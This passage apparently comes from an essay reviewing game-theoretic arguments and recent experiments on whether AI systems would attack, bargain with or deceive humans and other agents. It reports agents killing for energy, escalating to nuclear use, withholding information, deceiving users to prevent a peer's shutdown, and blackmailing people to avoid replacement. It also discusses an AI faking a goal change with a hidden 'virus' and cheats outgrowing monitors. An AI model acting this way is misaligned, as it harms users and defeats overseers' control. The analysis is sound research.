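| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000, although they could have had 3,000 each.

Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would make the AI better off only by making people worse off, and that people couldn't credibly promise to honour that right as the AI became more capable. A general peace treaty has a similar defect, because nobody would be left to sue if the AI broke it by killing everyone.

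Small exchanges are easier to enforce. For example, people might give an AI some computing power in return for a new medicine, and a court could deal with a breach. Each exchange benefits both sides, and a war would end all future exchanges. Suppose peaceful trade is worth v to each side in every period, with a discount factor of 0.9. Peace is then worth 3,000 + 10v, while a successful surprise attack is still worth 5,000. Trade makes peace the better choice if v is above 200.

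Each side would still attack if it expected the other to, because it would then get 1,000 rather than nothing by attacking. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein think that even if the law couldn't force either side to comply, it could help by giving millions of separate actors a shared expectation of what the others will do.

The rights could also shift the balance of power, because an AI that can own property can buy computing power and become stronger. That might give people a reason to strike early. Salib and Goldstein's proposal works best if the gains from trade grow faster than people's fear of the AI's growing strength.

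### Whether the stronger side would keep the law

A much stronger AI could cancel these rights or ignore them. Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI of moderate power, and accept that the most powerful systems "may simply not need anything from humans". Mohseni argues that the gains from trade shrink towards zero as an AI stops depending on what people supply. In the example above, the AI has reason to attack as soon as v falls below 200, so trade would stop protecting people long before it became worthless.

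Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage may keep human work valuable for longer than many expect. But as Armstrong's example showed, an AI that gains from trade may gain far more by attacking.

Another reply is that powerful AI systems would need the law themselves. *Against Coercion* (2026), which proposes legal personhood for AI, argues that superintelligences would keep to such a contract partly to protect themselves from one another. An AI that seized people's property might alarm every weaker AI.

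This gives AI systems a good reason to have laws, but those laws need not cover people. Slave-owning societies enforced contracts between free citizens while denying the same protection to slaves. The line between machines and people is also easy to recognise, like the rivers and borders at which armies sometimes stop. AI systems could therefore agree to respect only each other's property without fearing for their own. People would be safer if removing their legal protection would disrupt the rest of the legal system, perhaps because people and AI systems jointly owned companies.

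Mohseni adds that if people can no longer enforce the law, something else has to. That could be another AI, in which case people depend on what that AI cares about, or a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a way of making its goals safer.

### Changing one's own goals

An agent that can't make others believe its promises might change its own goals so that it wants to keep them. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that promises to reward a woman, Alice, if she helps it. The AI would gain nothing by rewarding her after she had helped, so she doesn't believe the promise and doesn't help. If the AI first changes its goals so that it would hate to break its word, and Alice can see the change, she has reason to trust it. The AI then gets her help, which may be worth more to its original goal than the reward it gives up.

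Bostrom predicted that agents would preserve their goals, but he allowed for this exception, in which an agent changes them. Miller and colleagues give three conditions for such a change: the AI must expect it to serve its old goal, the AI must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to at least partly observe its goals.

The growing AI in the earlier example could meet all three. Suppose it adopted the goal of always leaving people 30 out of every 100. That would be worth 700 by its original standard, more than the 690 it could expect if people attacked. People would get 300 and have no reason to strike first.

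But the AI would do better still if people believed it had changed when it hadn't. To convince them, it might show them its code, or submit the code to a program that reveals only its goals. Miller and colleagues also suggest that it could rewrite itself to make its goals easier to read. It could still hide a virus that would restore its old goals later. Its new self would want to remove the virus and might spend a lot of effort looking for it. Even the suspicion of a virus makes the change less useful for winning trust. A neural network would be especially hard to check, because people can read every number in it without knowing what it will do.

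### Merging goals

Two agents can go further and adopt a common goal. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI that wants paperclips and another that wants thumbtacks. Each changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks, so neither has a reason to betray the other.

What each agent gets from a merger depends on how the common goal is written. Suppose a paperclip and a thumbtack use the same amount of metal, and the agents give paperclips a weight of 70% and thumbtacks 30%. If each extra item always adds the same value, the merged agents will make only paperclips, because each piece of metal adds more value that way, and the thumbtack AI will get nothing. To get a 70–30 division of the metal, they would have to write the division into the goal or have each extra item of a product add less value than the last. With a goal of 0.7 log x + 0.3 log y, for example, where x and y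 are the numbers of paperclips and thumbtacks, they would use 70% of the metal for paperclips. A merger with people would have the same problem, and people would find it much harder to specify their side of the goal.

A merged goal can also change again. In Miller and colleagues' example, a third AI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips threatens war unless the others adopt its goals. Given their current goals, they should agree, because the extra thumbtacks would outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The original paperclip AI would then have voluntarily agreed to two changes to its goal and ended up hating paperclips. It could have protected itself by committing in advance to refuse any later change that was bad for its original goal. But its partner might then trust it less, because it would still be favoring its old goal.

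An agent can use the same methods to make threats believable. Miller and colleagues describe two agents who get nothing unless they agree on how to split $100. If one visibly changes its goals so that it would hate to accept less than $80, the other will probably accept $20. An AI that can bind itself is therefore a better partner for people only if it uses that ability to make promises rather than threats.

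### Reputation with third parties

An AI might also keep its promises to people so that others would deal with it later. Miller and colleagues doubt that this is always enough, since a single betrayal may gain the AI more than all the later deals would. An AI that can rewrite its goals also has less to lose, because after cheating one partner it can change itself to reassure the next.

They suggest that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent in the solar system might still expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe, who could learn something about its goals from how it had treated life on Earth. It might treat people well to make a good impression. This depends on such agents existing, finding out what happened, and caring about it. The last condition is the most doubtful, because treating people badly would show how the AI behaves towards those who can't hurt it, which might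 not worry an equal very much.

The argument is stronger for third parties on Earth. If several AI systems of different strengths exist here, the weaker ones may care whether the strongest keeps its agreements with people, because it could later treat the weaker systems the same way.

### What the weaker side can use

People can't rewrite their own goals or show anyone their code, so the AI has to be the one to use most of these methods. Miller and colleagues think an AI far more powerful than everyone around it would have no reason to use them. People can only ask for such changes while the AI still has something to fear or gain from people.

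In the example of the growing AI, people could ask it to change its goals now, while they have a 30% chance of winning a war. In the next period, their chance would be only 5%, so their threat would be weaker. Mohseni similarly concludes that people should build commitment devices while they can still halt the development of more capable AI. But a device built today has to constrain an AI that may later be clever enough to escape it.

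People can also divide a large exchange into small steps, so that neither side has much to gain by cheating at any step. Another option is to ask for payment in advance, as in Thompson's model.

Weaker agents can keep control of something the AI needs, such as chips or electricity, but only if they act together. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same input from any of several identical groups, they will undercut one another until each gets no more than it would have had without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. If one small group controls the input, that group may do very well, and everyone else depends on how it treats them.

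Openness can hurt a weak party. Miller and colleagues give the example of a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker will leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, but if it can't tell which it faces, it will only raid the fields. A defender known never to lie can announce that the castle is strong, so if it stays silent, the attacker will infer that the castle is weak and destroy it. People with few ways left to resist an AI might be better off if it didn't know how few they had, though this kind of secrecy is also one of Fearon's causes of war.

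### Peaceful terms that leave people little

Suppose the AI's chance of victory rises from 70% to 95% in three steps instead of one. People then no longer have a reason to strike first, because at each step the AI can give them enough of the current prize to make waiting as good as fighting:

| Period | AI's chance of victory | People's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 96.5 |
| 2 | 77.5% | 98 |
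| 3 | 86% | 94 |
| 4 and every later period | 95% | 4 |

These shares are worth 290 in total, exactly what people could expect from a war in the first period. Neither side ever gains by fighting or breaking the agreement. People have nearly everything for three periods, then almost nothing from then on. A slower rise in the AI's power prevents the war but doesn't improve the terms people end up living under.

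Mohseni explains why such a result is possible. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the bargaining failed, and a strong AI can make that outcome much worse for people than their situation before the AI existed. If people originally had all 100, the final agreement leaves them with 4. They could still be as well off as before if technology made each unit of resources 25 times as useful to them. Mohseni points out that growth wouldn't give an indifferent AI a reason to satisfy people, and that technology can reduce their need for land, food and energy only up to a point.

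In Mohseni's model, the largest share people can get from an indifferent AI is the fraction of its output it would lose without their help, plus the fraction they could destroy if bargaining failed. Suppose these are 15% and 10%. People can then get at most 25%, and an AI with enough bargaining power will give them less. If the AI becomes ten times as productive but people can do no more damage than before, the second fraction falls to 1%. If the AI also needs them for only 5% of its output, they can get at most 6%.

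People would lose nothing if bargaining failed and the AI left them alone. But an AI that always wants more would still have a use for their land and energy, and Mohseni notes that it might outbid them for both without violence.

An agreement with many AI systems also has to survive competition among them. Suppose honest systems leave people 4% of their resources, while cheats leave nothing and grow faster. Mohseni finds that the cheats spread unless their expected penalty is at least 4% of their resources. If monitors catch half of the cheats and take a tenth of the resources of those they catch, the expected penalty is 5% and the cheats die out. If the monitors catch only 30%, the expected penalty is 3% and the cheats spread. If the monitors are themselves AI systems from the same population, they catch fewer cheats as cheating becomes more common. Even if they catch half when cheating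 is rare, the cheats take over once they make up more than a fifth of the population. More generous agreements are harder to protect. If honest systems left people 20% of their resources, the expected penalty would have to be at least 20%, four times the most these monitors could impose.

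## How current AI systems treat other agents in experiments

Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in situations where the agents can attack, cheat, help or protect others. Such an agent is a program that describes a situation to a language model in words and carries out the action the model writes in reply. Unlike the small networks in Gathering, a language model has learned from a huge amount of human writing, and its developer has usually trained it further to be helpful and avoid harm. So if the model attacks another agent, it may have worked out that this serves a goal, but it may also be imitating a story or doing what the prompt seems to ask for.

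### Scarcity and attack

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents competing for food. Agents used energy at every step and died when they ran out. They could gather energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take its energy. The prompt explained these rules but gave the agents no goal.

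In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and nothing to gather. Masumori and Ikegami also ran a version that added one sentence, telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or shared:

| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked in the "game" | Shared in the "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
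| GPT-4o | 83 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One agent wrote to its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." Masumori and Ikegami think such models have learned a survival instinct from human writing.

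The table can't show how much of the aggression came from scarcity, because the paper reports no trials in which the same two agents had plenty of energy. In a larger simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared a lot but still attacked occasionally. Every rate in the table is a multiple of one-sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of the six normal trials and one of the six "game" trials, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about 8% of the time.

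*Survival at Any Cost?* compared levels of scarcity. Four copies of the same model tried to last 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery, give power to one another, or take ten units at a time from a grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. When power was scarce, all four could survive by taking 2.5 units each from the battery. In the other conditions, they started with enough power to survive without taking any.

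Scarcity of power significantly changed how often agents used the forbidden grid in five of the eleven models. Four copies of Qwen 2.5 72B used it about 31 times per run when power was scarce and about 20 times when it was most abundant. The 20 uses when power was abundant are harder to explain than the increase when it was scarce, because an agent that only wanted to last 13 turns had nothing to gain from them. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, however scarce power was. Models behaved significantly differently from each other in about 84% of pairwise comparisons at the same level of scarcity, so the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as scarcity. Hardly any agents gave power to one another, and only about half of those that avoided the grid survived, although all of them could have survived by cooperating.

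In *The Energy Society*, agents rarely harmed one another. Five small open models used energy for every word they generated and earned it by answering questions. An agent could use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question so that nobody earned energy from it. Only one model did this, four times, and only when the prompt told agents to maximise their own energy.

But sabotage destroyed the reward instead of transferring it, so a selfish agent had little reason to use it. Agents with selfish instructions did more often advise several others to attempt the same question while avoiding it themselves, which would have made the others split the reward. The researchers also tested sabotage and a shortage of questions only in separate runs.

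### Crises between states

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose their actions at the same time. The actions could differ from the announcements, and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. After one side made a nuclear threat or attack, the other de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing badly. Three games included all-out nuclear war, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a more extreme one, to represent accidents.

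In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four matches against the other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. In games with a deadline, it won six out of eight and used nuclear weapons in every game. Payne suggests that its training had made it reluctant to escalate, but that the prospect of certain defeat could overcome this reluctance. This fits Shulman's account of when an attack is worthwhile, since a side about to lose everything has little left to risk. But the deadline may not have been the only cause of the difference, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, as Payne acknowledges.

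It is also hard to tell how much of the aggression came from the roles. The models played national leaders, and the prompt described one of them as unpredictable. In the games about a rising and a declining power, models always reasoned that they should act before the balance shifted, much as in Fearon's commitment problem. But the prompt for a rising power included the line "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated it when explaining its attacks. The lack of concessions is more surprising, because the models had the option to surrender or make smaller concessions every turn.

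### Cooperation when it pays and when it is free

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the other player got 0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time when they play the game only once.

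The players knew that the game would last ten rounds, so nobody could punish a player for defecting in the last one. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth, compared with 10–20% for people in similar games. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may instead have failed to reason backwards from the end of the game.

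Gemini's behaviour is a small example of the sudden turn that Bostrom feared from his system that calculates digits of pi. Its play in the first nine rounds gave little indication of how it would play in the tenth. However, defecting at the end is the textbook answer to a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Affonso gave the options meaningless labels, but a model could still have recognised the payoffs.

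Other models seem to cooperate largely regardless of what they gain from it. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated essentially every time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, whether they saw no earlier rounds or 80 of them. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one earlier round, but only 25% when it saw 80. These models answered without first reasoning in writing. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that the choices of models that did reason first depended more on the other player's strategy than those of models that didn't, as one would expect if the reasoning models were working out which choice would bring a higher payoff.

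Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, studied whether AI agents would help each other when they lost nothing by it. Ten copies of a model each held different pieces of information and needed pieces from the others to finish their tasks. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy, and the researchers told every agent to maximise the group's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as perfect cooperation would have allowed, OpenAI's o3-mini 50%, and the more capable o3 only 17%.

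To find out whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or just incompetent, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95%, so it knew how to ask for what it needed and finish tasks. When the program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer, o3 reached 15%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 was withholding information. They conclude the same about o3-mini, which reached 17% in that condition, but this is less convincing because o3-mini had truthfully answered about 95% of requests in ordinary runs. The many automatic requests may have confused it.

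Withholding information helped neither the group nor the agent that withheld it. An agent that cared only about its own tasks would have had no reason either to give or to withhold an answer. A small bonus for each truthful answer made the models that had been withholding information share more.

Instructions can also produce generosity that may not benefit the group. In *The Energy Society*, agents almost never gave energy away when the prompt told them to maximise their own, but they often revived others that had run out when it told them to maximise the group's total. One small model spent 29% of its turns giving energy away and ran out itself in two of five runs. Nearly all the gifts went to two larger models, which earned less than half a unit for each unit they used, so the gifts probably lowered the group's total.

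### Whether more capable models behave better

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the two-agent test, although Masumori and Ikegami count both among the larger models, which they describe as more aggressive. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between their eight models' general ability and how well they worked together (0.16, where 1 is perfect).

Affonso found that cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models, from 50% for GPT-4o mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but rose among Google's, from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its cheaper ones about 40%. Affonso attributes most of these differences to how each developer trains its models.

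As in Gathering and Wolfpack, greater ability didn't make agents consistently kinder or more ruthless. These experiments also show that a more capable model can treat other agents quite differently from the same developer's previous model, and that nobody could have predicted the change from its test scores.

### Other AI systems and people

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) gave eight models tasks that could lead to another AI system being shut down. They told each model about its past dealings with the other system but never asked it to protect that system. All eight models sometimes deceived or disobeyed their users to prevent the shutdown. The models did this even for systems that had been uncooperative, and more often for cooperative ones, in up to 99% of runs.

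An agent that expected to work with a useful partner again would have an instrumental reason to save it, but this doesn't explain why the models also protected uncooperative ones. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the researchers, who suggest that models may have learned from human writing to protect others. They also mention a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". If AI systems were loyal to one another in particular, rather than averse to harming any agent, they would be more likely to form the kind of coalition against people that Bales described.

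*Peer preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, tested this by replacing the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job. In four models, there was no significant difference in how often the model protected the AI and the employee. This is good evidence against a strong loyalty to other AIs, although losing a job is not the same as permanent shutdown. If a model thought shutdown was much worse, protecting both equally might mean that it cared less about the AI than about the person.

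The replication confirmed that models protect cooperative peers more often, but the exact rates are uncertain. Its results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the originals by more than 20 percentage points, and Potter and colleagues also got different results when they retested it. Some Claude models refused openly rather than deceive anyone, on the grounds that the shutdown was unethical. In the Qwen 3.5 family, larger models tended to protect others less, though the decline was not steady.

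Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025) studied whether models would harm people to protect themselves or their goals. According to Rogelberg, it tested 16 models that could send emails and read sensitive information. Some blackmailed officials or leaked secrets to competitors, although Anthropic had seen no such behaviour from its Claude models in real use. Models sometimes blackmailed people when the only problem was a plan to replace the model, much as Omohundro's chess robot has reason to stop anyone trying to unplug it.

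*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* reran these scenarios on five newer models, ten times for each combination of model, scenario and goal. Gemini 3 Pro behaved harmfully most often, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never did. Warnings not to harm people had little effect, even with a threat of shutdown. Instructions that clearly ranked the model's goals worked much better, especially when more specific. The researchers conclude that the harmful behaviour probably came from conflicting instructions, not from an instinct for self-preservation.

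That explanation is incomplete, because a model that causes harm after several explicit warnings hasn't simply missed its user's objections. A strict ranking also changes what the model is trying to achieve, as well as clearing up confusion, and an agent that reasoned instrumentally would respond to that change too. The rerun shows that developers can reduce this kind of behaviour in the scenarios tested, but it doesn't establish what caused it.

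### Instrumental reasoning and other explanations

An agent that reasons instrumentally should change its behavior when the gains change, but not much when only the wording changes. In several experiments, agents did respond to changes in the gains. Gemini 3 Pro stopped cooperating once defection could no longer lead to punishment, and agents that had been withholding information shared more when offered a bonus for it.

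In another test, Masumori and Ikegami told agents to fetch a treasure and warned them that the only route crossed a poisoned area where they would soon die. If an agent values survival only because it helps the agent get the treasure, it should be willing to die if it can reach the treasure first. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead in every trial. GPT-4o did so in only a third of trials, though it always went when the route was safe. Masumori and Ikegami interpret this reluctance as a survival instinct. If they are right, GPT-4o was treating survival as a final goal, which Omohundro's argument doesn't predict. But GPT-4o may instead have expected to die before reaching the treasure.

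Many results fail the second half of the test. *Survival at Any Cost?* added messages telling agents that they felt guilty after using the forbidden grid and satisfied after helping others. Under scarcity, this reduced Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate of forbidden use from 69% to 15%, although the grid supplied as much power as before. But new wording can also give an agent relevant information. An agent that learns it is in a game may conclude that nobody will really die, so GPT-4o could have had a sensible reason to attack less or more.

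A model might also be imitating stories, playing a role, following a leading prompt, responding to signs of a test, or acting out of habits it acquired in training. Different controls help to separate these explanations:

| Explanation | Useful control | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human stories | An abstract game with meaningless labels | Models still differed greatly in how much they cooperated |
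| Role-play | The same choice with a different role | Calling the situation a game changed GPT-4o's attack rate but not Gemini 2.5 Pro's |
| A leading prompt | Neutral wording and several options | Softer words for "kill" made little difference in the grid world |
| Recognition of a test | Telling the model outright that it is in a test | Newer models behaved only slightly better in the blackmail scenarios |
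| Trained habits | The same model at several stages of training | One small model protected its peers about equally often at three stages |

None of these controls is decisive by itself. An abstract game removes the story, but a model's response may still reflect the game's resemblance to a textbook problem. The comparison of training stages started with a model already trained on examples of good answers, because the earlier version couldn't use the experiment's tools. The comparison therefore can't show whether the tendency came from human writing or from those examples.

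Some prompts make it especially hard to learn anything about a model's own tendencies. In one prompt from *Survive at All Costs* (2026), the model can either follow the law and ethics or preserve itself. It must then write "superficial" thoughts to show users and "true inner thoughts" that nobody will know. A model could easily infer that the researchers expect it to be secretly selfish. The grid-world prompt was much more neutral, but it still listed killing as an available action, and agents had to describe their feelings.

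A model that recognises a test could look either better or worse than it is. Claude Opus 4.5's written reasoning in the blackmail scenarios usually identified them as tests, so its perfect record may not predict how it would behave elsewhere. Gemini 3 Pro treated the scenarios like puzzles, and might be more careful if they seemed real. Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem, but researchers have less control over the conditions. Rogelberg reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems and found 698 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. Such behaviour therefore occurs outside experiments, but most of it could have nothing to do with gaining power over anyone.

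Imitation and instrumental reasoning can also occur together. People write a great deal about how to get what they want, so a model could learn to plan by learning to predict what they write. An agent that empties someone's bank account does the same harm whether it is playing a thief or needs the money for a goal, but the explanation matters for predicting what it will do next. An agent playing a thief might stop if its role changed, while one that needed the money would look for another way to get it if it were blocked.

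### What changes when one agent is much stronger

None of these experiments gave an agent a decisive strategic advantage. Most put copies of the same model together, or models of roughly similar ability. In Payne's games the two countries had different strengths, but both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An agent that spares a rival under those conditions may do so because it expects retaliation, because it objects to killing, or because it has a habit of restraint. Only the last two could protect a rival that could no longer retaliate, and a habit might not persist if circumstances changed.

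The agents also had few of the options that would matter most to a powerful AI. In the grid world, they could kill a neighbour, share with it or walk away, but they couldn't tax it every year or gradually build something that did its work better. Most runs ended within a few dozen turns, so they provide little evidence about how an agent would weigh a small loss now against a gain that lasts for thousands of years.

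Researchers could test the effect of strength more directly by varying one agent's chance of winning a fight while keeping the wording and the prize the same. Under Shulman's condition, a goal-directed agent will start attacking once that chance passes some threshold. If an agent stayed peaceful even when it was certain to win, fear of defeat couldn't be the reason. Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments with more capable ones, so researchers would have to repeat the test for each new model. They would also have to convince the model that its victory was real, and a much more capable model might be harder to fool.
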